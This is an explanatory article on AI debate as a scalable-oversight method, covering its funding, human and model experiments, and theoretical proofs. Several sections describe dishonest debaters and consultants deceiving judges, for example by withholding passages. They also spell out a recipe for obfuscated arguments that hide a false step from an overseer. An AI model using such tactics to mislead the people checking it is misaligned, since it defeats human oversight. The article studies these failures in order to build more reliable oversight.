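OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total, to a fund whose research agenda includes debate, the method it dropped. This doesn't show that OpenAI has changed its mind about debate. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* doesn't mention debate, and says that the company has no influence over which projects get money. It argues that companies like OpenAI should do the research that needs their best models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers explore ideas that might matter if today's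 main methods fail.

UK AISI's announcement links to a full list of awards but doesn't break the £27 million down by method, so it doesn't show how much is for debate. None of the three grants it describes is for debate. Debate is prominent, though, among the problems the fund wants people to work on. In The Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory*, better debate rules are the first of nine topics, with ten suggested subproblems, and at least two other topics also come from the team's debate proofs. But complexity theory is only one of the fields the project supports.

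Any total would also depend on what counts as debate. One of those three grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This partly resembles debate, but the announcement does not suggest that the two components compete for a judge's verdict.

### Resolution and its $160 million grant

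Irving told 80,000 Hours that he left UK AISI in 2026 because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States, so his departure isn't evidence of how the institute regarded debate. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, both from the alignment team, joined him in founding Resolution, and other members of the team followed. The remaining founders came from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. The organisation launched in June under the name Sequent, which the founders changed two weeks later after learning that a startup was already using it.

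UK AISI lost several of the people who had planned its debate research, much as OpenAI had five years earlier. It's unclear whether any of the institute's staff still work on debate. The institute could still fund debate research, since it planned to open a second round of Alignment Project grants in the summer of 2026.

Resolution initially hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million. It received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Resolution says $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving describes the grant as its largest ever for AI safety in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In 2024, it committed $168 million to all its work on technical AI safety, security and building up the field.

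The grant doesn't mean debate has become the field's favourite idea. Coefficient Giving's spending in those areas had also grown quickly, and was on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving describes the grant as support for a new organisation "led by Geoffrey Irving scaling rigorous alignment research", without mentioning debate. Only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the funder's confirmation of the grant, which is long enough to form a view of the people and their plans but not to find out whether the methods will work.

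Resolution hasn't said how much it will spend on debate, and the amount could be a few million dollars or several times that. Irving listed six initial research areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas (the consistent characters that models take on), agent foundations and philosophy. Debate falls under scalable oversight, along with amplification and Bengio's approach. If Resolution divided the base grant equally among the six areas, scalable oversight would get $18 million, and some of the complexity theory would probably also be about debate. But Irving said the areas need not be the same size, and some of the money is meant for other groups.

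Irving's expectations have broadened since 2018. When 80,000 Hours asked which technique he expected to work, he named a combination of personas, a better understanding of how models learn, and scalable oversight. He also said he hadn't fully understood the problem of obfuscated arguments until a couple of years earlier. Resolution warned in its launch announcement that debate is "useless" if honest play is the best strategy in theory but training never reaches it in practice. The founders therefore wanted people who study learning and people who design debates in the same organisation.

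### Would debate have survived without Irving?

Other researchers would probably have taken up debate without Irving, but as scattered experiments rather than a programme. Bowman's work grew out of the 2018 paper on debate. Irving gave advice, but the people running the work had their own reasons to want it, so it would most likely have gone ahead without him. However, it seems to have ended in 2024, so it could not have kept debate research going until now.

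DeepMind's case is harder to judge. It published its first debate experiments with language models within months of Irving's departure, which suggests that they started while he was there, and he had argued for debate inside the company for years. DeepMind might never have begun the work without him, but it was able to continue after he left.

UK AISI's agenda and Resolution depended on Irving much more directly. A government institute would be unlikely to choose debate as its first worked example if its chief scientist had not been the lead author of the original proposal. Much of the recent theory and most of the new money can be traced to him. Counting the organisations that have taken up debate therefore overstates how many groups independently looked at the evidence and decided in its favour.

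Some newcomers seem to have taken up debate research independently. At IALAB, a University of Buenos Aires laboratory with no apparent connection to OpenAI, Victoria Carro and colleagues wrote a 2025 paper about whether AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. Spinelli and Carro also offer a public demonstration in *Are AI debaters more persuasive when they believe what they're arguing?* Two models argue opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and a third model judges them. Kenton and colleagues cite three more debate studies from 2026, led by Gould, Elasky and Wells.

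These groups could start because debate has become cheap to try. In 2019 OpenAI had to recruit and pay people to play the debaters, but now anyone with access to a few language models can run hundreds of debates in an afternoon. Debate is therefore unlikely to disappear again as it did after 2020, whatever happens to Irving or Resolution. Training a large model by debate is still expensive, though, and few organisations outside the big AI companies can do it.

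### What companies use in training

Companies already use AI systems to supervise the training of other AI systems, but they mostly seem to do it without debate. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's judgment of an answer supplies the reward. In self-critique, a model looks for faults in an answer, which may be its own. Unlike debate, neither method includes an opponent rewarded for finding the most damaging fault.

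In Anthropic's constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues described in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and then compares pairs of answers to provide a reward for training. No second model tries to defeat the first. Anthropic has said that it used this method to train its Claude models.

Irving believes that the large companies have trained their models against the models' own critiques since OpenAI's o1, the 2024 model that began the current generation of reasoning systems. He isn't certain, because he wasn't working at any of the companies during that period. When he described the companies' overall strategies to 80,000 Hours, he mentioned models supervising themselves, training models to have good character, and close monitoring, but he did not say that any company used debate.

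The closest thing to debate in a released model may be the training of DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released for anyone to download. Li and colleagues describe a "debate-like" method that Shao and colleagues used in 2025 to train the model in mathematics on a large scale, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Like a rebuttal in a debate, the second criticism discourages the critic from inventing faults. But the method is not itself debate, because the critic's reward depended on whether its scores matched those of human experts, not on whether it beat the model that wrote the proof.

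Li and colleagues had good reason to mention a stronger example if they knew of one, and one of them, Brown-Cohen, works at a company that trains leading models. That company's own debate training was an experiment, and Kenton and colleagues do not suggest that Google used debate to train any released version of Gemini. This evidence is indirect, and companies keep many details of their training secret. Still, it would be surprising if debate were in regular use and neither Irving nor Brown-Cohen had hinted at it.

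A company could have sensible reasons to avoid debate even if it worked. In DeepMind's experiment, half of each training batch went to the critic, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two sides stable. Irving expects the alignment methods that work may well be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and that companies racing each other will struggle to choose them. He thinks even a method two to ten times slower might be usable during a temporary, last-minute pause of at least a few months.

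Adoption by AI companies would also be weak evidence that debate works as intended. Companies keep a training method if it improves results they can measure, but debate is meant for questions where nobody can check whether the answer is right. Every company could adopt a version of debate that raises mathematics scores, and it could still fail on the questions it was designed for.

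## Debate experiments with people, before and after the gap

OpenAI's experiments with human debaters ended when the researchers ran into obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither side can find. Other groups resumed experiments with people in 2022. They found no benefit from debate at first and later a fairly clear one, but on tasks where an obfuscated argument would be hard to build.

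### Physics questions at OpenAI

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding more than calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a worse answer by any means available. The judges could read everything the debaters wrote, but they didn't know enough physics to settle the question alone. The team wanted them to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

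The team had also tried reading comprehension, with debaters who could see a whole text and a judge who saw only quotations. It preferred physics because the judge then has to cope with unfamiliar concepts as well as missing information. Most later researchers chose reading comprehension.

At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen no debate, or only one side's explanation. But the workers tended to rush. The team then found better judges and let them question the debaters, but the debates still failed, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on one. The researchers then gave up statistical comparisons and ran debates mostly among themselves, so they could find and block the dishonest side's tricks one at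 a time.

The simplest trick was evasion. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a different question. To prevent this, the researchers had each side make two to four short claims, which the other side could object to. The next round dealt with a single disputed objection, and the judge ruled on whatever remained at the end.

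This made ambiguity more useful to the dishonest side. Suppose a debater says that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg's displacement" increases, so the tub overflows. The debater can say the phrase meant the ice alone if the opponent doubts that the displacement increases, or the ice and the air together if the opponent doubts that the tub overflows. Explaining this to a judge in 250 characters is hard. The researchers responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. The copy has to pick one meaning without knowing which will be convenient. An AI system is easy to copy, but for human debaters the team proposed using a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate.

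By the end of 2020 Barnes and Christiano had dealt with several more problems. A dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reached anything simple enough to judge. The researchers made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. A debater could also gain by exaggerating. If something is 98% likely and one side says 99.99%, that side will look better 98% of the time, so the researchers scored the probabilities themselves instead of counting wins. They also screened the judges, accepting only people who answered all five reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

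The problem they couldn't fix had first appeared in 2019, in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both sides, knew that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. On the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. When she returned to the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. She could still have appealed to perpetual motion, but the judge would then have had to weigh one whole argument against another, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

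### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians knew it was the product of two smaller primes, but nobody had found them. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says yes, and supports this with a test that detects composite numbers and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says no, picks a number X, and makes two claims:

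1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one claim must be false, but the dishonest debater has chosen X so that both look equally likely. An opponent who could reliably tell which one to attack would be able to factor RSA-2048. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

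Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular case would defeat debate. A judge could probably learn that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors, so a failure to find a mistake means more in one case than in the other. They were more worried by a general recipe, which they set out in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, choose some statement A that is as likely to be true as false. Then assert A, and also assert "if A, then F". Together these imply F. Exactly one of them is false:

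- If A is true, then "if A, then F" is false, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood.
- If A is false, the first assertion is false, and "if A, then F" counts as true because its condition never holds.

The debater can defend each assertion in the same way. To support A, the debater picks another uncertain statement B and asserts B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. If A is true, both hold. If A is false, exactly one fails, and which one depends on B. Doing this for both original assertions gives four statements, one of which is false. The number of statements doubles at every level, but still only one is false.

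After ten levels there are 2^10, or 1,024, statements at the bottom. A judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise the statement is sound, as it would be in an honest argument of the same size. Suppose the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be honest or obfuscated. One sound statement raises the probability of honesty from 50% to about 50.02%, and a hundred different sound statements raise it to about 53%. To have an even chance of catching the flaw, the judge has to check 512 statements. An opponent who has to guess which half to attack at each level reaches the false statement with probability (1/2)^10, also 1 in 1,024.

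If the judge accepts any argument that the opponent fails to refute, the dishonest debater wins. Rejecting all such arguments also fails, because a dishonest opponent can always say that a long, correct argument probably contains an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano sketched two honest arguments for comparison. Each already had around 30 steps when less than half filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

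In the physics debates, the dishonest side followed a looser version of the recipe. It picked a relevant claim that an honest person might make, one that would probably be true if the dishonest side's answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if that answer were wrong. It then argued for that claim in the same way, and continued until it was either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

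As a remedy, readers of the report suggested having both sides write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote the other's mistakes. Barnes and Christiano had already considered this, but it works only when the whole argument is short enough to write down. Another suggestion was to debate whether an argument looked suspicious. But an expert may be suspicious because the approach feels messy to someone who has solved many such problems, and a layperson can't check that.

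The evidence that obfuscated arguments are a general problem was thin relative to its effect on the programme. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws in the physics arguments, the team replied that it hadn't tested this systematically and would be excited if someone did. In 2025 Barnes said it was plausible that the recipe would not work for arbitrary claims. She also thought the honest debaters might have done better with arguments that drew on several independent lines of evidence, so that one mistake would not invalidate the whole case. Even so, Li and colleagues call the problem a major obstacle for earlier theoretical work, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial remedy.

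### Reading-comprehension debates, 2022 to 2024

The next experiments with people came from New York University, about 16 months after Barnes and Christiano's report. They used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers and select supporting passages. 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to choose between two answers. All could look at the story, while some also saw the selected passages and others saw both the passages and the arguments.

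The arguments did not help the workers, who were most accurate when they had only the passages. The two arguments had been written separately, so neither contained a rebuttal of the other, and Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need the two sides to respond to each other.

Six months later, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a reply to each argument. They also kept only the better half of 32 trial judges and gave them up to five minutes. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the passages alone, 72.8% with the opening arguments as well, and 72.2% with the replies too. The differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the scoring to favour abstaining unless judges were at least 75% sure, the small disadvantage of reading arguments nearly disappeared.

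Michael and colleagues then obtained the first clearly positive result. They used the same collection of questions but showed the judges only short extracts from the story, which the debaters quoted and the software marked as genuine. A judge could question the debaters and prolong the debate for as many rounds as seemed worthwhile, with a small deduction in points. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of the university's debating team.

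Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where the expert had no opponent. If the methods were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 4% of the time. Debates were also shorter, and on average revealed only 3.5% of the story. The researchers collected debates for about four months before adding consultancy, and the pool of debaters changed in the meantime, so the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. They reported partial checks for this.

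In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early. More practice could reduce both kinds of mistake. Dishonest consultants, by contrast, deceived judges 40% of the time, often by withholding the passage that would have exposed them, and a more skilled consultant would presumably do this better. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges did about equally well with debate (78%) and consultancy (80%), partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

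A few months later, AI debaters had become good enough for debate to help judges more than consultancy did. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, trained 30 human judges and kept 21, who made 953 judgements in the final test. The debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. The judges, who again could not see the stories, were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

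Khan and colleagues also compared debates in which the judge could ask questions with debates that the judge only read afterwards, and found that judges were equally accurate in both. This makes the judge's questions a less likely reason that Michael and colleagues succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had not. A more likely reason is that Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, since someone who can skim a story may learn as much from it in a few minutes as from two people arguing about it.

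The results are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments add anything to a story and some well-chosen passages. Michael and colleagues asked whether an opponent makes an untrustworthy expert safer to listen to, which could be true even if debate is no better than a good set of quotations. The second question is probably more relevant to supervising AI systems, because a future supervisor may not have the equivalent of the story to skim. But Parrish's comparison is a useful warning that some of debate's benefit may come from the evidence it brings out and not from the arguing.

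### Debates about facts, with human and model judges

Stories suit these experiments because no judge has an opinion about them beforehand, whereas people often have opinions about real disputes. Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with judges chosen for their differing beliefs, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Carro, Mester and colleagues used less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and the imaging of black holes, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Their participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

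The study had 507 participants in five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 of them. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Another 80 people spoke to a single consultant instead, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change easily explained by chance. Their confidence still rose, from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The two groups started from different levels, so it helps to count the people who changed their minds:

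| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

Debate corrected 35% of the people who had been wrong, and consultancy corrected 41%. Among people who had been right, consultancy misled 44% and debate only 11%. So in this experiment the opponent seems to have protected correct beliefs more than it corrected mistaken ones. That protection is still valuable if the expert may be lying. But 57.6% accuracy is not far above guessing, and chance could explain the difference between the two groups' final accuracies.

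Carro and colleagues also combined their participants' answers in groups of three. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident participants raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%, but discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. Using several judges may therefore help if they decide separately.

The same debates helped AI judges much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but it was the only one of eight models to improve significantly when the researchers simply asked for its opinion before and after. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and did no better with consultancy. All three small open models got worse, including Gemma 3 4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

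In other trials the researchers told the models to start from a true or false belief about the subject. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 7 and 10 percentage points from debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 again gained nothing. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after they had to reach a consensus, and outnumbered copies often gave up correct answers. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models improved by talking, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

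Most of the models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn than people who started near 50%. The larger models were also not much weaker than the debater. Given these differences, it would be too strong to conclude that debate works for people and not for models. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, which would fit the better results with hidden stories. Still, a model that falls from 72% accuracy to near chance is being misled, whatever it knew beforehand, and the small models' drop in accuracy is a bad sign for any plan to save money by using them as judges.

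### What should a human experiment measure?

Irving and Barnes have both criticised how researchers have studied debate since the two left OpenAI. In 2025 Irving said that later experiments on scalable oversight, including debate, had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. He hoped for more experiments with people and for sets of questions designed to expose the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained, better-informed judges who would engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted researchers to test whether judges reach the right answer with very high reliability, instead of whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small margin takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

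Barnes's standard fits the purpose of debate better. A 10-point advantage over consultancy helps someone who has to take advice from an untrustworthy expert. But training tends to teach debaters whatever fools the judge, and average accuracy against debaters who haven't learned it gives little warning. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their dishonest debaters might have missed a winning strategy or given up too easily, and they saw no good way to tell from the transcripts.

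Neither of the strongest later results quite reaches OpenAI's old target of 90%, partly because some questions were faulty. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5% on theirs. When their judges were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. In Khan's experiment, keeping only the answers given with at least 75% confidence, about two-thirds of the total, raised accuracy to 94%. A training process could use only those answers, though a debater might then learn to make judges confidently wrong.

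Comparing debate with a baseline shows how much it helps judges, which Barnes's approach doesn't. OpenAI's reports rely on examples of debates and arguments, so an outsider can't tell how often the dishonest side won or whether a new rule reduced that number. Even a 90% success rate would show little benefit from debate if the judges could have reached 85% alone. The choice of baseline also matters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that consultancy may encourage automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine, and cites a critique of using consultancy as a benchmark. A good experiment would probably report judges' accuracy with no help and with a consultant, but count debate as a success only if judges were almost always right against determined opponents.

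None of these later studies tested obfuscated arguments, the obstacle that ended OpenAI's programme. Only Michael and colleagues reported on them directly, and they said that such arguments were not a significant problem in their setting. This is as one would expect, because an honest debater who has read a short story can usually find the sentence that contradicts a false claim, and the judge can trust the quotation. That leaves little room for a debater to hide a flaw in a long chain of uncertain claims. Michael and colleagues recommended watching for the problem in debates on harder questions. Khan's debates relied on quotations in the same way, and Carro and colleagues describe their task as structurally simple, since its difficulty comes from unfamiliar facts and not from long reasoning.

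Researchers could test this directly by teaching the recipe to physicists or mathematicians, paying them for every judge they fooled, and asking equally good experts to find the false step. If the experts usually found it, OpenAI's obstacle would seem much less serious. If they didn't, the researchers could check whether trained judges could tell these arguments from honest ones, and in which subjects. Barnes and Christiano's team said in 2020 that it would be excited to see a similar check.

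OpenAI's pause in human debate experiments was a choice about staff and priorities, not a result of the weak language models of the time. The company already had suitable questions, a web interface, screened judges and debaters who knew how to build the arguments. The first three New York University studies also obtained their main results with human debaters, using methods that were available in 2020. But Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to their final results, and by the middle of 2021 OpenAI had lost most of the people who could have run such experiments.

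Barnes and Christiano's advice to turn to theory or machine learning was reasonable for anyone looking for a solution. It was a weaker reason to stop experiments with people, because nobody had yet measured how often the problem occurs, and such experiments could have done that in 2021.

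## What has been proved about debate since OpenAI stopped

Researchers at Google DeepMind began following the theoretical half of Barnes and Christiano's advice in 2023. They have since proved that an honest debater with limited computing power can win in several settings where the 2018 analysis assumed unlimited power. None of their proofs shows how a judge could trust long, fragile arguments, the problem that stopped OpenAI's project.

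### From PSPACE to NEXP, and back to MA

Complexity theory groups problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n^2. Theorists who study debate use P to represent what a human judge can work out alone. NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, like a completed sudoku. PSPACE, which is probably far larger, contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as counting an astronomically large collection one item at a time.

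Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 how debate takes a judge from P to PSPACE. Let H be a judge who answers yes or no to a question q in polynomial time. Alone, H can settle only problems in P. If a debater may first make a statement x0, the debate can settle whether some x0 makes H say yes, which covers NP. If an opponent may then reply with x1, x0 has to make H say yes whatever the reply. After n turns of perfect play, the answer is yes exactly when

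∃x0 ∀x1 ∃x2 … H(q, x0, x1, …, xn−1) = yes,

where ∃ means "there is a statement" and ∀ means "for every reply". The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom perfect play, over polynomially many turns, gives the right answer. The judge reads one exchange out of exponentially many and relies on the debaters to have considered the others. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy, and did not expect practical learning algorithms to solve all of PSPACE.

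Debates of this kind can't settle problems beyond PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by searching every possible exchange, using only about as much memory as one transcript. Barnes and colleagues got past this limit with their rule for cross-examining copies of the opponent. Suppose the opponent describes a computation of 2^n steps, and the computer's memory at each step is too large for the judge to read, so the opponent can only describe it vaguely and can reinterpret the description later. But if a debater can ask the copies about any single bit, their answers will contradict each other unless the opponent has settled every bit in advance. This is like having to commit to an exponentially long proof, and problems with proofs of that length make up the class NEXP.

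Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected to have such debaters, but they had hoped that models could represent huge arguments compactly and unpack whichever part the judge needed. Obfuscated arguments made them give up that hope. They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, named after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is clever but untrustworthy, gives Arthur a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, perhaps choosing at random what to check.

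In practice, this means the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement ruled out much of what experts know. An expert can often be rightly 90% confident of an answer but unable to write an argument, in a reasonable time, that a layperson could check step by step.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues mostly accepted this limit and asked how little human judgement a debate within it could need. In their model, doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater runs in polynomial time and the judge does far less work, while the dishonest debater may have unlimited time. They represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. The debaters consult it by predicting what people would say, so only the judge's questions take up human time.

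The black box is also a reason to have two debaters. Some of the field's best-known theorems show how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful prover, but they don't hold when the work includes calls to a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by making two provers compete.

In their simplest protocol with cross-examination, one debater, Alice, writes out a computation of T steps. The other, Bob, points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If each question to the oracle, which stands for human judgement, has length l, an honest debater needs O(T log T) time, and the judge needs O(l log T) time and O(1) human judgements. The O means "up to a constant factor", so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

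People often disagree, so a second theorem lets the oracle answer yes with some probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out a study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges this, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in thousands of such estimates could add up. The theorem therefore assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every probability the oracle uses changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The honest side then wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate can raise that rate. The judge needs O(K^2) human judgements. Every computation of T steps meets the condition with K of about T, but the judge saves effort only if K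 is well below the square root of T.

A constant number of judgements can still be large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires 192 × 150^2 × ln 100, or about 20 million, answers to the disputed question. Constants in such proofs are usually much larger than necessary, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different ones, so this figure doesn't predict how many answers debate would need in practice. But the theorem does not show that a realistic number of raters would be enough.

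Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments because Alice has to show all her steps, and Bob has time to check them. This is a lot of work for Alice. If she had written a large program, she would have to explain every part of it well enough to answer any plausible objection in advance, whereas in a recursive debate she would have to defend only the parts Bob questioned.

### Prover-estimator debate

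*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first released in June 2025, brings back recursion but has Bob, the estimator, give a probability for each part of Alice's claim instead of picking out the false part. Alice, the prover, picks a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She then defends that part in the same way, until the debate reaches something a human judge can decide. If neither of them can find the flaw in her argument, she can't find a mistake in his estimates either, so she gains nothing.

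An honest Alice can do well only if she can answer every subquestion her argument raises and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug found a benefit, the claim that most of them did has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. A chain of q steps that must all be true has ρ = q, the worst possible value.

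If an argument has d levels and each claim splits into q parts, the main theorem has two halves:

- **Completeness:** if Alice is honest and her argument meets both conditions, her expected score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** for any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who keeps her average score to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η. P is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that can be as small as one likes.

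Alice therefore can't earn the full score unless she is nearly always right. To meet the requirement that the debaters have similar ability, Bob needs a circuit of size O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d^2/η^2), each part of which may consult Alice's strategy. He may need much more computing power than she does, but the amount doesn't depend on how hard her subclaims are.

A second theorem describes where training should end up if Bob always gets to adapt to Alice's latest strategy. At such an equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if each condition fails on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. This requirement is demanding, since with ρ = 4, three levels and a target of 95% accuracy, each condition could fail on only about one question in 25,600.

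### One round with numbers

Suppose Alice says that most of three drug trials found a benefit, and in fact all three did. Two of the trials would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ = 1.5. She splits the claim once, into the three trials, and can then score in three ways:

1. She gets 1/ρ^2, or 0.44, times the probability that Bob first gives to her answer.
2. She gets 1/ρ, or 0.67, times any gap between that first estimate and what his estimates for the trials imply.
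3. She picks one trial and gets the gap between Bob's estimate for it and the judge's verdict.

For the last two, she loses the same amount if she gets the direction of Bob's error wrong. Bob's score is always the negative of hers.

| Bob's estimate for the claim | Bob's estimate for each trial | First estimate | Inconsistency | Judge | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
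| 40% | 60% | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 100% | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |

In the second row, Bob keeps his story consistent by saying there is a 60% chance that exactly two trials found no benefit, with every pair equally likely, but the judge catches him at the end. In the third row, he tells the truth about the trials, which exposes his first estimate. Either way, he does worse than if he had been honest throughout.

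Now suppose Alice lies by saying that a number is prime and that none of ten ranges contains a factor. Exactly one range does contain a factor, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives her main claim a probability of 0%, and gives each range a 90% chance of being free of factors. His estimates are consistent, so Alice's only chance is to pick a range and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and the other time she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to choose the range himself and lost nine debates in ten.

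Bob can also use the same estimates to defeat an honest Alice. If the number is prime and Bob says all this anyway, the judge picks a range, finds no factor in it, and Bob loses 0.1. Under the scores from the drug example, he would have lost 0.44 by admitting the truth, so he does better to lie. Alice's argument fails if any of its ten subclaims is false, so ρ = 10. Scores based on ρ = 10 would make Bob honest again, since he would then lose only 0.01 by admitting the truth. But Alice's reward for an honest argument also falls to 0.01, and every further level of splitting divides it by ten. Training would need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, which for such a fragile argument is no better than checking parts at random.

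The protocol therefore helps most when ρ is much smaller than q, as with a majority of many studies. But splitting a claim into many parts makes Bob's job much harder. The factor q × 2^(3q) is 1,536 for three parts and about 11 billion for ten. The proof gives this factor as an upper limit, so a cleverer Bob might manage with far less.

The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities where it should have used the separate probability of each part. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version lists them as authors.

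### How much the judge reads, and what happens when the judge is wrong

In February 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to debaters with unlimited computing power and asked how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They defined a question's Debate Query Complexity (DQC) as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to be sure of deciding correctly. Suppose a computation consists of s elementary operations. Alice writes down the result of each, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads log2(s) bits to find the operation Bob chose and three more to check it.

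Their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)},

where PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a hint of polynomial length for each size of question. Every problem that an efficient debate can settle is therefore one where the judge can read very little. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge can't read fewer than log2(n) bits, and choosing what to read at random saves three bits at most.

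Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question of a million bits needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is closer to the minimum than to a typical figure. Their formula gives 23 queries for a computation of a million operations and 63 for one of 10^18, which is still small. The bigger limitation is that only the judge saves effort. Alice still has to write down every operation, and Bob has to find the mistake, which he can't do when the argument is obfuscated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

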